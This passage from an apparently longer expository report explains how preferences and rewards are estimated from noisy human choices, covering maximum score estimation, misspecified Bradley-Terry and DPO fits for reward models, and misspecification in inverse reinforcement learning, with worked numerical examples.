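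Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is easy to do by hand when there are only a few options. Suppose a person chooses ten times from each of three pairs, picking A over B seven times, B over C eight times and C over A six times. These majorities form a cycle. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 choices, and the next best, B, C, A, contradicts 13. The method therefore picks A, B, C and attributes the narrow majority for C over A to chance. Looking for the most probable ranking, assuming the same error rate for every pair, would give the same answer, but minimising contradictions doesn't depend on that assumption.

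Chambers and colleagues designed the method for much larger sets of options, such as all lotteries over certain prizes. They prove that the estimate converges to the true preference if the following conditions hold, along with a technical one on the set of options:

- The person satisfies bounded accuracy.
- The experimenter draws options independently at random, and every region of the set of options has some chance of being drawn. Ties have probability zero.
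- Every preference in the class is locally strict. This means that if x is at least as good as y, then some options very close to x and y are strictly ranked in the same direction. It rules out regions in which the person is indifferent between everything.
- The class is closed, so a sequence of preferences in it can't converge to a preference outside it.

The last condition prevents overfitting. Suppose someone prefers more money to less, and the experimenter asks about amounts between 1p and £1. Another preference could agree on all those amounts but rank £0 equal to £1, with utility falling steeply from £0 to a low point just below 1p. If the experimenter then tests smaller amounts, the low point can be moved closer to zero, so for any finite set of choices between positive amounts, some such preference fits perfectly. As the low point approaches zero, these preferences converge to one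 that ranks £0 at least as high as everything else, which is not locally strict. A closed class of locally strict preferences therefore can't contain the whole sequence.

The proof extends the argument for maximum score. Let q(x,y) again be the probability of picking x over y. Whenever a candidate preference wrongly ranks y above x, its expected agreement falls by q(x,y) − q(y,x). Bounded accuracy makes this difference positive, so the true preference has the highest expected agreement. The analyst needs only the sign of each difference, so they can compute the estimate without knowing the error probabilities.

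The number of choices required does depend on those probabilities. Let r be the smallest loss in expected agreement from using any preference at least a distance η from the true one. If the class has a finite VC dimension, the number of choices needed to get within η of the truth with probability 1 − δ grows no faster than ln(1/δ)/r². This resembles the formula for majority vote, with r in place of the margin. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs for which the class contains a preference matching every possible pattern of answers.

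The theorem proves that the method eventually works, but its guarantees are too loose for planning an experiment. With a VC dimension of 1, an r of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the explicit bound is about 7 million choices. For expected utility with d prizes, the bound grows like 1/η^(8(d−1)+4) as the error η shrinks, if accuracy rises in proportion to small differences in utility. With three prizes, halving the error would multiply the bound by 2^20, or about a million. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the cube-root rate should apply under the usual conditions, and halving the error would then require only eight times as many choices.

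### Finding the best fit is hard

In the jobs example there was one unknown weight, and the ten offers divided its possible values into 11 ranges. More features make the search much harder. With ten features and 1,000 choices, the possible weights typically fall into about 5 × 10^21 regions. The score is constant within each region and jumps at the edges, so a computer can't find the maximum by following a slope uphill.

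Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, note that maximum score estimation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Modern solvers can rule out many regions of the parameter space at once, but studies that apply them to maximum score typically stop at around 1,000 observations. Datasets for training reward models are often many times larger.

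The usual solution is to replace the count with a smooth penalty, called a surrogate loss. Let m be the utility difference in favour of the option the person chose, according to the candidate weights. Each choice adds 1 to the count if m is negative and 0 if it is positive. With the logistic loss, each choice instead adds ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 0.05 when m is 3, 0.74 when m is −0.1 and 3.05 when m is −3. The total has no separate valleys for a search to get stuck in, so a computer can minimise it quickly even with millions of choices.

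But 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed choice, and the logistic loss is minus its logarithm, so minimising the loss is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. An analyst who wanted to avoid a noise formula, but switched to logistic loss to save computing time, therefore gets the same estimate as the formula would have given, with the same sensitivity to answers like the refusal at £36.

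### When the logistic fit still gives the right weights

*Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a fit with logistic or similar loss recovers the correct relative weights even when the noise formula is wrong, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2) as the sample size n grows. Two conditions matter most. First, the choice probability must depend only on the utility difference and cross 1/2 where that difference is zero, though the curve needn't be logistic. Second, given a pair's utility difference, the expected value of each feature difference must be proportional to that utility difference. This holds, for example, if the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

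The utility difference computed from wrong weights equals the true difference times a constant, plus some extra variation. Under the condition on features, this variation averages zero at every level of the true difference. The logistic loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so removing the variation cannot raise the average loss. The weights that remain are proportional to the true ones.

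An experimenter who designs the options can meet the condition on features by drawing the differences from a suitable distribution. The condition on choice probabilities is an assumption about people, and it is much stronger than bounded accuracy. The inmates in the rectangle experiment would violate it. The n^(−1/2) rate depends on this extra assumption about the errors, so it doesn't contradict Chamberlain's result.

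Other surrogates may work better when errors vary between pairs. In simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues, support vector machines did better than logistic regression when the errors were uneven and there were few features relative to the number of choices. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is 1 − m when m is below 1, so it grows about as fast as the logistic loss for large contradictions. It is zero when m is 1 or more, so choices that the weights already predict by a wide enough gap add nothing to it.

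For neural networks, there may be no general guarantee that a loss close to the lowest possible means a correct ranking. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, consider two answers so similar that no network in the chosen class can give them scores more than 0.01 apart. Even if raters always prefer one of them, the lowest possible logistic loss on that pair is 0.688. A network that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, which is almost as low, although it hasn't learned which answer raters prefer. Mohri and Zhong restore a guarantee by requiring a minimum gap between scores, and recommend a smaller gap for answers with similar meanings.

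Their counterexample shows that a universal guarantee is impossible without further conditions. It is an extreme case, since all the data come from one pair of nearly identical answers and a tie counts as a mistake. Developers will often care little about the order of two such answers, and the case is weak evidence that reward models misrank answers that clearly differ.

### Settling for a range

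Horowitz and Lee avoid both the hard search and the surrogate by not looking for a single best set of weights. Their main method applies when features take a limited number of values, so that many choices share the same feature differences. It has three steps.

1. For each kind of question, use Hoeffding's inequality or a large-sample approximation to check whether the majority is too large to be a fluke.
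2. Treat each convincing majority as a constraint on the weights, and ignore the others.
3. For a new pair, find the largest and smallest utility difference that the constraints allow. If both have the same sign, predict the choice. Otherwise, decline to predict.

Suppose an analyst asks one person about three job offers, 200 times each. The person accepts 25% of the time when extra commuting pays £12 an hour, 45% at £18 and 80% at £30. For 95% confidence in all three results, a majority has to exceed about 61%. The person refuses £12 75% of the time and accepts £30 80% of the time, so an hour of commuting costs them between £12 and £30. The 55% majority against £18 is too small to narrow that range. The analyst can predict that the person would usually accept £35, but can't predict what they would usually do at £20.

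With many features, finding the largest and smallest difference is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly even with many constraints. It is easier than maximum score because the analyst assumes every convincing majority is correct and so never has to decide which ones to overrule. If no weights satisfy all the constraints, either a majority was a fluke or the model is wrong.

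Horowitz and Lee prove that declining to predict is the best policy for someone who wants to limit the worst outcome, provided that declining is less bad than a wrong prediction. This policy is reasonable for an AI system that can ask its user before acting. When an analyst must make a prediction and wants to limit the worst expected loss, Horowitz and Lee recommend flipping a coin in the unclear cases.

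### Reward models when near-ties are rare

Luo and colleagues also show that their bound on the reward lost to imperfect estimates falls like N^(−β/((d+2β)(3−2α))) as the number of comparisons N grows. Here β measures how smoothly the true reward varies, d is the number of input dimensions, and α measures how clear preferences are in Tsybakov's margin condition.

If β is half of d, the exponent is −1/12 when the analyst assumes nothing about near-ties. Halving the bound then takes 4,096 times as many comparisons, compared with 256 times as many when α = 1/2. This factor falls towards 16 as α approaches 1. Real language models have so many input dimensions that the formula can't predict how much data they need, but it indicates how much clear preferences can help.

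This result still requires a noise formula, because Luo and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the link function (for example, logistic or normal).

### The price when the formula is right

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, an analyst who assumes only bounded accuracy loses nothing on a single pair, but can't use choices that are informative only with the formula. Suppose a person picks A over C 75% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The model then implies that A is better than B and would win 56% of direct choices between them. If the analyst asks 500 times about each of the two pairs that include C, the 1,000 answers compare A with B about as precisely as 200 direct choices between them would. Under bounded accuracy alone, the analyst can't tell from these answers whether A or B is better, as in the earlier yardstick example.

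Simulations by Liu and colleagues show how large the loss can be when the analyst pools choices to estimate weights. The simulated person cared about two normally distributed features and made logistic errors. Each estimate's error was the angle between the estimated and true weights.

| Number of choices | Typical error, maximum score | Typical error, logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21° | 12° |
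| 1,000 | 14° | 6° |

Maximum score was less accurate with 1,000 choices than the logistic fit was with 250. Since the logistic error shrinks like n^(−1/2), the logistic fit would have needed only about 175 choices, roughly a sixth as many, to match maximum score with 1,000. To match maximum score with 250 choices, it would have needed a little under a third as many. This fraction keeps falling as the sample grows. If the same rates continued, maximum score with a million choices would be as precise as the logistic fit with about 17,000. However, maximum score's typical error would then be only 1.4°, which is small enough for many purposes.

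## Fitting the wrong noise formula to pairwise comparisons

When people's choices follow the logistic curve, a Bradley-Terry fit needs far less data than maximum score. But the fit gives every option a score even when choices don't follow that curve. Sometimes only the distances between the scores are wrong. In other cases the order is wrong too, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct it.

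### Right order, wrong distances

The constant-error chooser from the earlier table has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and picks the better option 73% of the time on every pair. If this person compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.36, 0.68 and 0. (Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to zero.)

The fitted order is correct, but the distances are too small. A 73% majority on its own corresponds to a difference of 1. Two steps of 1 would imply that the person picks A over C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 73%, so the best compromise shrinks each step to 0.68. The fit would be the same if this person's utilities were 100, 1 and 0, so the distances don't measure how strongly the person prefers A.

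The fit gets even the order right only because all the pairs come up equally often. Add a fourth option, D, which is worse than C, and suppose the person compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The fit puts a difference of about 1 between the two options in each pair. A is then about 1 above D and B is about 2 above D, so the fit ranks B above A.

### Better than even on every pair, but the wrong order

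Suppose another person prefers A to B and B to C. Their choices also satisfy bounded accuracy, but the margins are very uneven. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for A, 1.33 for B and 0 for C, so the fit ranks B first.

| Pair | How often the person picks the first option | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 35% |
| A or C | 51% | 67% |
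| B or C | 95% | 79% |

This follows from the rate at which the log-probability of the observed choices changes as A's score rises. If p is the model's probability that A wins a given comparison, each comparison A won contributes 1 − p to this rate, and each one A lost contributes −p. The sum is A's actual number of wins minus the number the model predicts. At the best fit, this sum is zero for every option, so the model predicts each option's actual number of wins.

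With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 51 + 51 = 102 times, B wins 49 + 95 = 144 times and C wins 54 times. When all pairs are compared equally often, an option with a higher score also has more predicted wins. The fit therefore ranks options by total wins, and B ranks first because it beats C in 95 of their 100 comparisons.

Such choices are plausible when A is hard to compare with B and C. For example, a rater might compare three answers to a medical question. B and C are short and nearly identical, but C has a garbled sentence, so the rater almost always picks B over C. A is long and technical. The rater would prefer A to both B and C if they could follow it, but they mostly can't, so they choose between A and the short answers almost at random. If the rater picked A over C 52% of the time instead of 51%, the choices would even satisfy He and Natenzon's moderate condition, and the fit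 would still put B first.

Ranking by total wins gives the right order if a better option always does at least as well as a worse one against every third option. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this, but bounded accuracy does not. In this example, A is better than B, but A beats C only 51% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time.

With unlimited data, the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices would be correct. Given 100 choices for each of the three pairs, the correct ranking A, B, C contradicts 103 of the 300 choices on average, and B, A, C contradicts 105. The difference is so small that A wins a majority against B only about 54% of the time. Neither method reliably finds the right order with that much data. An analyst who assumes only bounded accuracy can see that the data don't settle whether A or B ranks higher, but the Bradley-Terry fit typically and wrongly puts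 B more than three standard errors ahead.

The analyst could find the problem by comparing the last two columns of the table. With 100 choices per pair, chance rarely moves an observed percentage by more than 10 points, but all three predictions here are off by about 16. This check needs repeated comparisons among the same options. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the data for training reward models usually compare each answer with another only once.

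### The answer depends on which pairs people compare

Pukdee and colleagues describe exactly what a Bradley-Terry fit converges to when the model is false. For a pair with true choice probability p and predicted probability q, let the misfit be

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. They prove that the fit minimises the average misfit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model is true, some set of scores makes every misfit zero, so the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the fitted scores are a compromise between pairs that depends on the weights.

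The next table shows how much this matters for the person who finds A hard to compare. The person's preferences and choice probabilities are the same in every row.

| Pairs compared, equally often | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.71 | 1.33 | 0 | B, A, C |
| A–B and B–C | 2.98 | 2.94 | 0 | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | 0.04 | 2.94 | 0 | B, A, C |
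| A–B and A–C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |

In the third row, the model predicts that the person would pick B over A about 95% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. If the person compares all three pairs, the pair of A and B has to come up 22 times as often as each of the other pairs before A and B have equal scores.

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that win counts give a ranking when every pair comes up equally often, but that unbalanced data have no natural ranking. Statisticians use models such as Bradley-Terry to produce one, so the choice of formula matters most when the data are unbalanced.

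One response is to define the score directly from the choice probabilities, without a noise formula. The result then doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards that rank language models by people's choices between their answers. One of its scores is the Borda score, an option's average chance of beating the others. For the person in the table, it is 51% for A, 72% for B and 27% for C, so B still comes first. Averaging the log-odds instead also puts B first.

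A third score, rank centrality, uses a random walk among the options, where the chance of each move is proportional to how often the new option beats the current one. An option's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. This gives 41% for A, 36% for B and 24% for C. The order is correct, but partly by luck, because with twenty options like C instead of one, B would come first again. These scores have a clear meaning whatever the noise looks like. For a leaderboard, the average win rate may be just what the reader wants to know, but it isn't the same as what a person prefers.

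### When the wrong curve gives the right weights

The results are sometimes better when the analyst estimates weights on features instead of a separate score for each option. Liu and colleagues showed that a logistic fit can then recover the correct relative weights from choices that aren't logistic, if one curve applies to every pair and the features have a suitable distribution. Ruud's *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (1983) had given conditions of this kind for models with the wrong noise distribution, and Li and Duan's *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) proved a similar result for a wide range of methods. Any elliptically symmetric distribution of the features, such as the normal, is suitable. Li and Duan also require the average loss to have a proper minimum, which it would lack if the person never made a mistake, because larger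 weights would then always fit better.

An analyst can easily violate the condition on features by asking simple questions. Suppose £100 more pay a month is worth 1 unit of utility to a nurse, and 10 fewer hours of night work are worth 3. The nurse follows the logistic curve on four choices in five and picks at random on the rest. The analyst only compares jobs that differ by either £100 in pay or 10 hours of night work. The nurse picks the better-paid job 68.5% of the time and the job with less night work 86.2% of the time. The log-odds are 0.78 and 1.83, so a logistic fit values 10 hours at £236 instead of £300. It wrongly predicts that the nurse would usually accept 10 more hours of night work for an extra £250.

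If the analyst instead drew the differences in pay and hours from normal distributions centred on zero, the fit would converge to £300 despite the random answers. The curve would still be wrong, but the error would scale both weights by the same factor.

Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, tested logistic fits on simulated data with several kinds of noise. The true weights were 1, and the average estimate was 0.96 with normal noise and 0.84 with two-valued noise. The estimated effect of each feature on the choice probability hardly changed. These results give limited reassurance because both features were normally distributed, so the theorem applied. The features also had the same weight and spread, so symmetry alone would have kept the ratio of their estimated weights right.

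Developers have no practical way to make the features of written answers follow a suitable distribution. Cramer reports that Ruud called the assumption behind his own result "too restrictive to be generally applicable". When the assumption fails, the estimated direction may be wrong even with unlimited data. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) gives an upper limit on the error for one common method.

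The analyst also can't solve the problem by reporting more cautious standard errors. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, explains that the usual "robust" correction is valid only if the estimate converges to the right value, which it usually doesn't when the choice model is wrong. In the nurse's case, a large sample would give a very narrow interval around £236.

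### Leaving the curve unknown

Another option is to estimate the curve along with the preferences. Song and colleagues do this for sports teams and other items that compete in pairs. In their model, each item has a fixed merit, other features such as home advantage may affect the result, and the noise has an unknown distribution. As the number of items grows, the estimated merits converge to the true ones, even if each pair meets only a fixed number of times.

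Like Manski's method, theirs needs one feature that varies continuously over a wide range. In their method, the range must be wide enough for this feature to outweigh everything else, including the noise. In a study of preferences, the feature could be a sum of money added to one of the options.

Kallus applies the same idea to language models. A common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It relies on the earlier formula in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/λ). Reading the formula backwards, the change in an answer's log-probability reveals its reward, up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. Every candidate model therefore implies a difference in reward for each pair of answers. DPO looks for the model whose implied differences best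 predict the choices on the logistic curve. Kallus proposes three methods that don't assume this curve:

- Profiling finds the increasing curve that best fits the choices for each candidate model, then picks the candidate with the best overall fit. It converges to the right model, but the theory doesn't establish how fast.
- Orthogonalising estimates the curve by looking at how often the first answer wins among pairs with similar implied differences. The method is designed so that small errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the trained model. If the set of candidates is simple enough, the error shrinks at about the same rate, n^(−1/2), as when the curve is known.
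- Ranking avoids estimating a curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. It looks for a model whose implied difference in favour of the first answer is larger in pairs that the first answer won than in pairs that it lost. This count is hard to maximise, so in practice Kallus replaces it with a logistic loss, which makes the method partly dependent on the logistic curve again.

The main simulation, which Kallus repeated 1,000 times, has 1,000 comparisons, 10 possible answers and prompts with 20 features. The simulated raters follow the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. When s is 0, this is an ordinary logistic curve, and a rater picks an answer with an advantage of 0.5 about 88% of the time. When s is 1.5, the curve is almost flat in the middle, so an advantage of 0.5 gives only 51% accuracy. An advantage of 1.5 gives 75%, and an advantage of 2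 gives 94%.

All the methods did well when s was 0. As s grew, DPO earned less reward for the same distance from the reference model. The ranking method still did well at small values of s but then declined too. Profiling did less well than the others at first but changed little as s grew. Orthogonalising was best throughout, so in this setting leaving the curve unknown did not noticeably hurt performance, even when the logistic curve was right.

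Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and the choices again came from the shifted curves, not from people. The methods performed similarly with a logistic curve, and DPO again fell behind as the curve became less logistic. This time the ranking method was the most stable of the three. Kallus cautions that the experiment is small, with only four repetitions, and that its results should be read qualitatively. The experiment shows that assuming the wrong curve can harm a language model's training, but not that real raters' curves differ from the logistic curve in this way.

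The three methods also assume that one curve applies to every pair, so they wouldn't help with the person who finds A hard to compare. If B is slightly better than A, a curve that is nearly flat in the middle and then rises steeply can give 50% for B over A, 51% for A over C and 95% for B over C. This curve fits the person's choices almost perfectly but ranks B first. With the Bradley-Terry model, the analyst could notice the problem because the fit is bad. With an unknown curve, the only sign is the gap between 49% and 50% for B over A, which takes thousands of choices to detect. With a realistic sample, the analyst couldn't tell whether the person prefers A but can't easily compare it, or slightly prefers B and misses small differences.

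Kallus suggests that developers who want to allow for some comparisons being harder than others could train on only the direction of each choice, using Horowitz's smoothed version of maximum score. The language model would then maximise a reward that orders the answers correctly, though perhaps not the true reward.

### Near-certain choices

The shape of the curve matters especially when people almost always make the same choice. On the logistic curve, raising the probability of a choice from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the difference in utility, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* how this sensitivity can distort predictions about pairs nobody has compared.

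In a version of Xu and Kankanhalli's example, people pick X over Z 99% of the time and Y over Z 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts they will pick X over Y 67% of the time. But if training produces 98.01% instead of 99%, the prediction for X over Y falls to 50%, and if it produces 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (Xu and Kankanhalli give the last figure as about 96%, but their formula yields 99.5%.) They prove that every smooth, symmetric curve that runs from 0 to 1 has this kind of sensitivity, so switching to the normal curve doesn't remove it.

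Occasional slips increase the error. Someone who clicks the wrong button once in 200 choices will pick X over Z at most 99.5% of the time. If Y beats Z 98% of the time, the model will predict that X beats Y at most about 80% of the time, however much better X is.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested for this sensitivity in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time, and no example compared the first with the third. The rate at which the second beat the third ranged from 0% to 100% across datasets. Small changes in the training data sometimes moved the trained model's preference from near 0% to near 100%. However, some of the large shifts did not occur where the theory predicted, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training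 may have contributed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that trained preferences can be unstable than that the Bradley-Terry formula is the cause.

### When a reward model keeps the order right

Many developers would reply that they don't need the Bradley-Terry model to be true. Sun and colleagues argue this in detail for developers who need only the order of the rewards, for example to pick the best of several generated answers. They call getting the order right "order consistency" and treat the Bradley-Terry model as one convenient way to achieve it. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

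Their argument assumes that a rater's accuracy is at least 50% and rises with the difference in reward, following some unknown curve. They prove that if a reward model agrees with nearly all the raters' choices, it also orders most pairs correctly. In one case, the model must match 99.5% of the choices, and the raters must be at least 97.3% accurate on 95% of the pairs, for the theorem to guarantee the correct order on just 65% of pairs. Experts in the GDPval study agreed with one another 71% of the time, so no reward model could predict new choices like theirs with 99.5% accuracy.

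A simpler argument supports the same conclusion with much less accurate raters. If accuracy depends only on the difference in reward between two answers and rises with it, a better answer wins at least as often as a worse one against every rival. Total wins then give the right order, and so does a Bradley-Terry fit when every pair comes up equally often. The fit also gives the right order when developers draw both answers independently from the same language model, as they often do. Rivals that appear more often then count for more, but each rival has the same weight for every answer, so the better answer still gets the higher score.

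This argument requires a reward model flexible enough to give each answer its own score, and enough data to learn those scores. Real reward models have to generalise from features that many answers share, so they can make the same kind of error as the fit to the nurse's choices. Mohri and Zhong showed, using nearly identical answers, that a network can have a low logistic loss and still get the order wrong. Developers who train a language model with a penalty for distance from the original model also need more than the correct order.

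A more flexible model doesn't help if some answers are harder to judge than others. The three-option model could give A, B and C any scores, and it still put B first. The classifier that Sun and colleagues propose would also put B first, because it estimates how often each answer wins, which is 51% of the time for A and 72% for B. If raters struggle to recognise the quality of long technical answers but easily spot a garbled sentence, both methods will tend to give the highest rewards to answers whose advantages are easy to see.

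## Wrong models of people acting over many steps

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from a whole sequence of actions, such as a drive across a city. Each action affects what the person can do next, so the analyst needs to model both how the person plans and how they slip.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a set of states, or situations, with several possible actions in each. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 81% as much. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

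An action's value, Q, is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. In the Boltzmann model of sequential behaviour, the person picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Their choices therefore reveal differences in Q, which combine present and future rewards. If a driver with β = 1 turns left rather than right 73% of the time, Q is higher by 1 for turning left. The choices don't show whether the driver likes the street on the left or something further along it.

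### Right at most steps, wrong overall

Someone who chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, with independent errors, gets all 20 right only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 60% accuracy, this happens about once in 27,000 attempts. Getting all 20 right more than half the time requires accuracy above 96.6% at each step. A person can therefore satisfy bounded accuracy at every step yet almost never follow the best plan.

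The analyst can still work out the best plan by taking the majority action at each step. Suppose each step has two possible actions, and a mistake doesn't change which choices come next. With 90% accuracy and five demonstrations, the majority action is correct at all 20 steps about 84% of the time.

This calculation depends on the errors being independent. If one person in ten misreads the map and gets every step wrong, while everyone else gets every step right, accuracy is still 90% at each step, but 90% of the sequences are perfect instead of 12%.

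*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposes a model for errors that repeat. Suppose, for example, that a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. An analyst who knows that the person just wants a short walk, and who uses the Boltzmann model, will still predict route B on the fifth day, because that model treats each day's error as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person settles on a policy, with probability proportional to e^(βJ), where J is the policy's expected total reward. Four days on route A are then good evidence that the person's policy favours route A.

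In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although it could learn a player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan knew the reward in these experiments and left reward inference for later work. Habits matter for reward inference too. Like the shopper who misread a label, a walker who always repeats their first choice reveals no more in four days than in one.

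### When only the best actions matter

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely when a wrong model of behaviour is harmless:

1. The person has a true reward, and their real way of choosing turns it into a policy.
2. The analyst observes this policy perfectly and finds a reward that would produce the same policy under the assumed model.
3. The assumed model is robust to the person's real way of choosing if every reward the analyst could find in this way is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is.

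The definition also requires that the assumed model would give an equivalent reward if it were true, and that it can produce every policy the person might follow. Skalse and Abate treat two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

They apply both standards to the three most common models. The first assumes that the person always acts optimally, and the second is the Boltzmann model. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random.

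| Assumed model | What it tolerates if only the optimal policies must be right | What it tolerates if the ranking of all policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Only a wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

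The Boltzmann model tolerates so much error under the weaker standard because an analyst who uses it always assigns the highest Q-value to the action the person is most likely to take. If that action is the best one, the inferred reward has the right optimal policy, however wrong the other probabilities are.

This condition is almost the same as saying that the best action is the most likely one. With two actions, it is bounded accuracy plus the rule for ties and a requirement that every action has some chance of being chosen. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms could do without that last requirement. The rule for ties is stricter, because equally good actions must be equally likely. Someone who usually takes the left of two equally good doors violates the condition, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the left door is better. A robot that then always uses the left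 door does no harm, because the doors are equally good.

The maximum-entropy model can violate the condition more seriously. Suppose going home is worth 1, while going to a park is worth 0.9 and leads to a choice of ten equally good paths. If the weight on the bonus is 1 and we ignore discounting, the choice of paths adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the park's appeal. The person goes to the park 90% of the time, although going home gives more reward. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that the park is better.

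The result for the Boltzmann model also assumes that the analyst considers every possible reward, so that one of them fits the behaviour exactly. If the analyst considers only weighted sums of a few features, none may fit exactly. The best-fitting reward can then lead the analyst to recommend the wrong action, as the logistic fit did for the nurse.

Even when the guarantee holds, it has limited use, because an analyst who only wants the best action in each state could record which action the person takes most often. The main reason to infer a reward is to use it in situations where nobody has watched the person act.

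### Wrong discount factors and new environments

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.99 can either take a reward of 1 now, or give up 1,000 now and get back 1,010.10 one step later. The second option is worth about 0 to them, so the first is better by about 1.

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 looks for any reward function that makes the immediate option better than the exchange by 1. One such function gives the immediate option a reward of 1 and the exchange a cost of 1,000 followed by a later gain of 1,020.41. But with the person's real discount factor, this function makes the exchange worth about 10, so it reverses the person's preference.

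*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a small error in the discount factor isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policies similar, though Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. They compare two rewards by removing the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies and scaling what remains to the same length. The distance between the rewards runs from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities.

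These theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards. The example above needs two large rewards that almost cancel, so an analyst with good reason to rule these out faces less risk. The wrong discount factor also does no harm if an analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model keeps using that factor in the same environment, because maximizing the inferred reward then means doing whatever the person did most often. Harm can arise when the analyst corrects the discount factor later or treats a short-sighted person as far-sighted. In the second case, the system copies the person's short-sighted choices.

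Moving to a new environment causes problems even if the model of behaviour is right. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is on time half the time. A reward of 10 for being on time and 0 for being late averages 5, and so does the reverse, so observing this choice can't distinguish the two rewards. If a new bus lane makes the bus punctual 90% of the time, the first reward values the trip at 9 and the second at 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for all three models, even a slight change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can leave the inferred reward at the maximum distance from the true one.

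According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining observations of people in several environments narrows down the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who acts on the same slightly wrong reward in every environment. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. Assuming the wrong beta only rescales the inferred reward.

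### How fast a modelling error grows

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. They measure error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and estimated parameters.

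A person setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1 illustrates the discouraging result. The best setting is low if a parameter θ is near 0 and high if it is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that when θ is below 0.001 they greatly overvalue a tiny range of settings around 1 and choose them about a billion times as often as the model predicts. An analyst who sees a single choice of 1 will then infer that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0. We can make the model's error as small as we like by narrowing the range.

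But if the divergence is 0.01, the person chooses a setting in this range about once in 2,000 choices. The example works because the data consist of a choice the person almost never makes. Hong and colleagues agree that their construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

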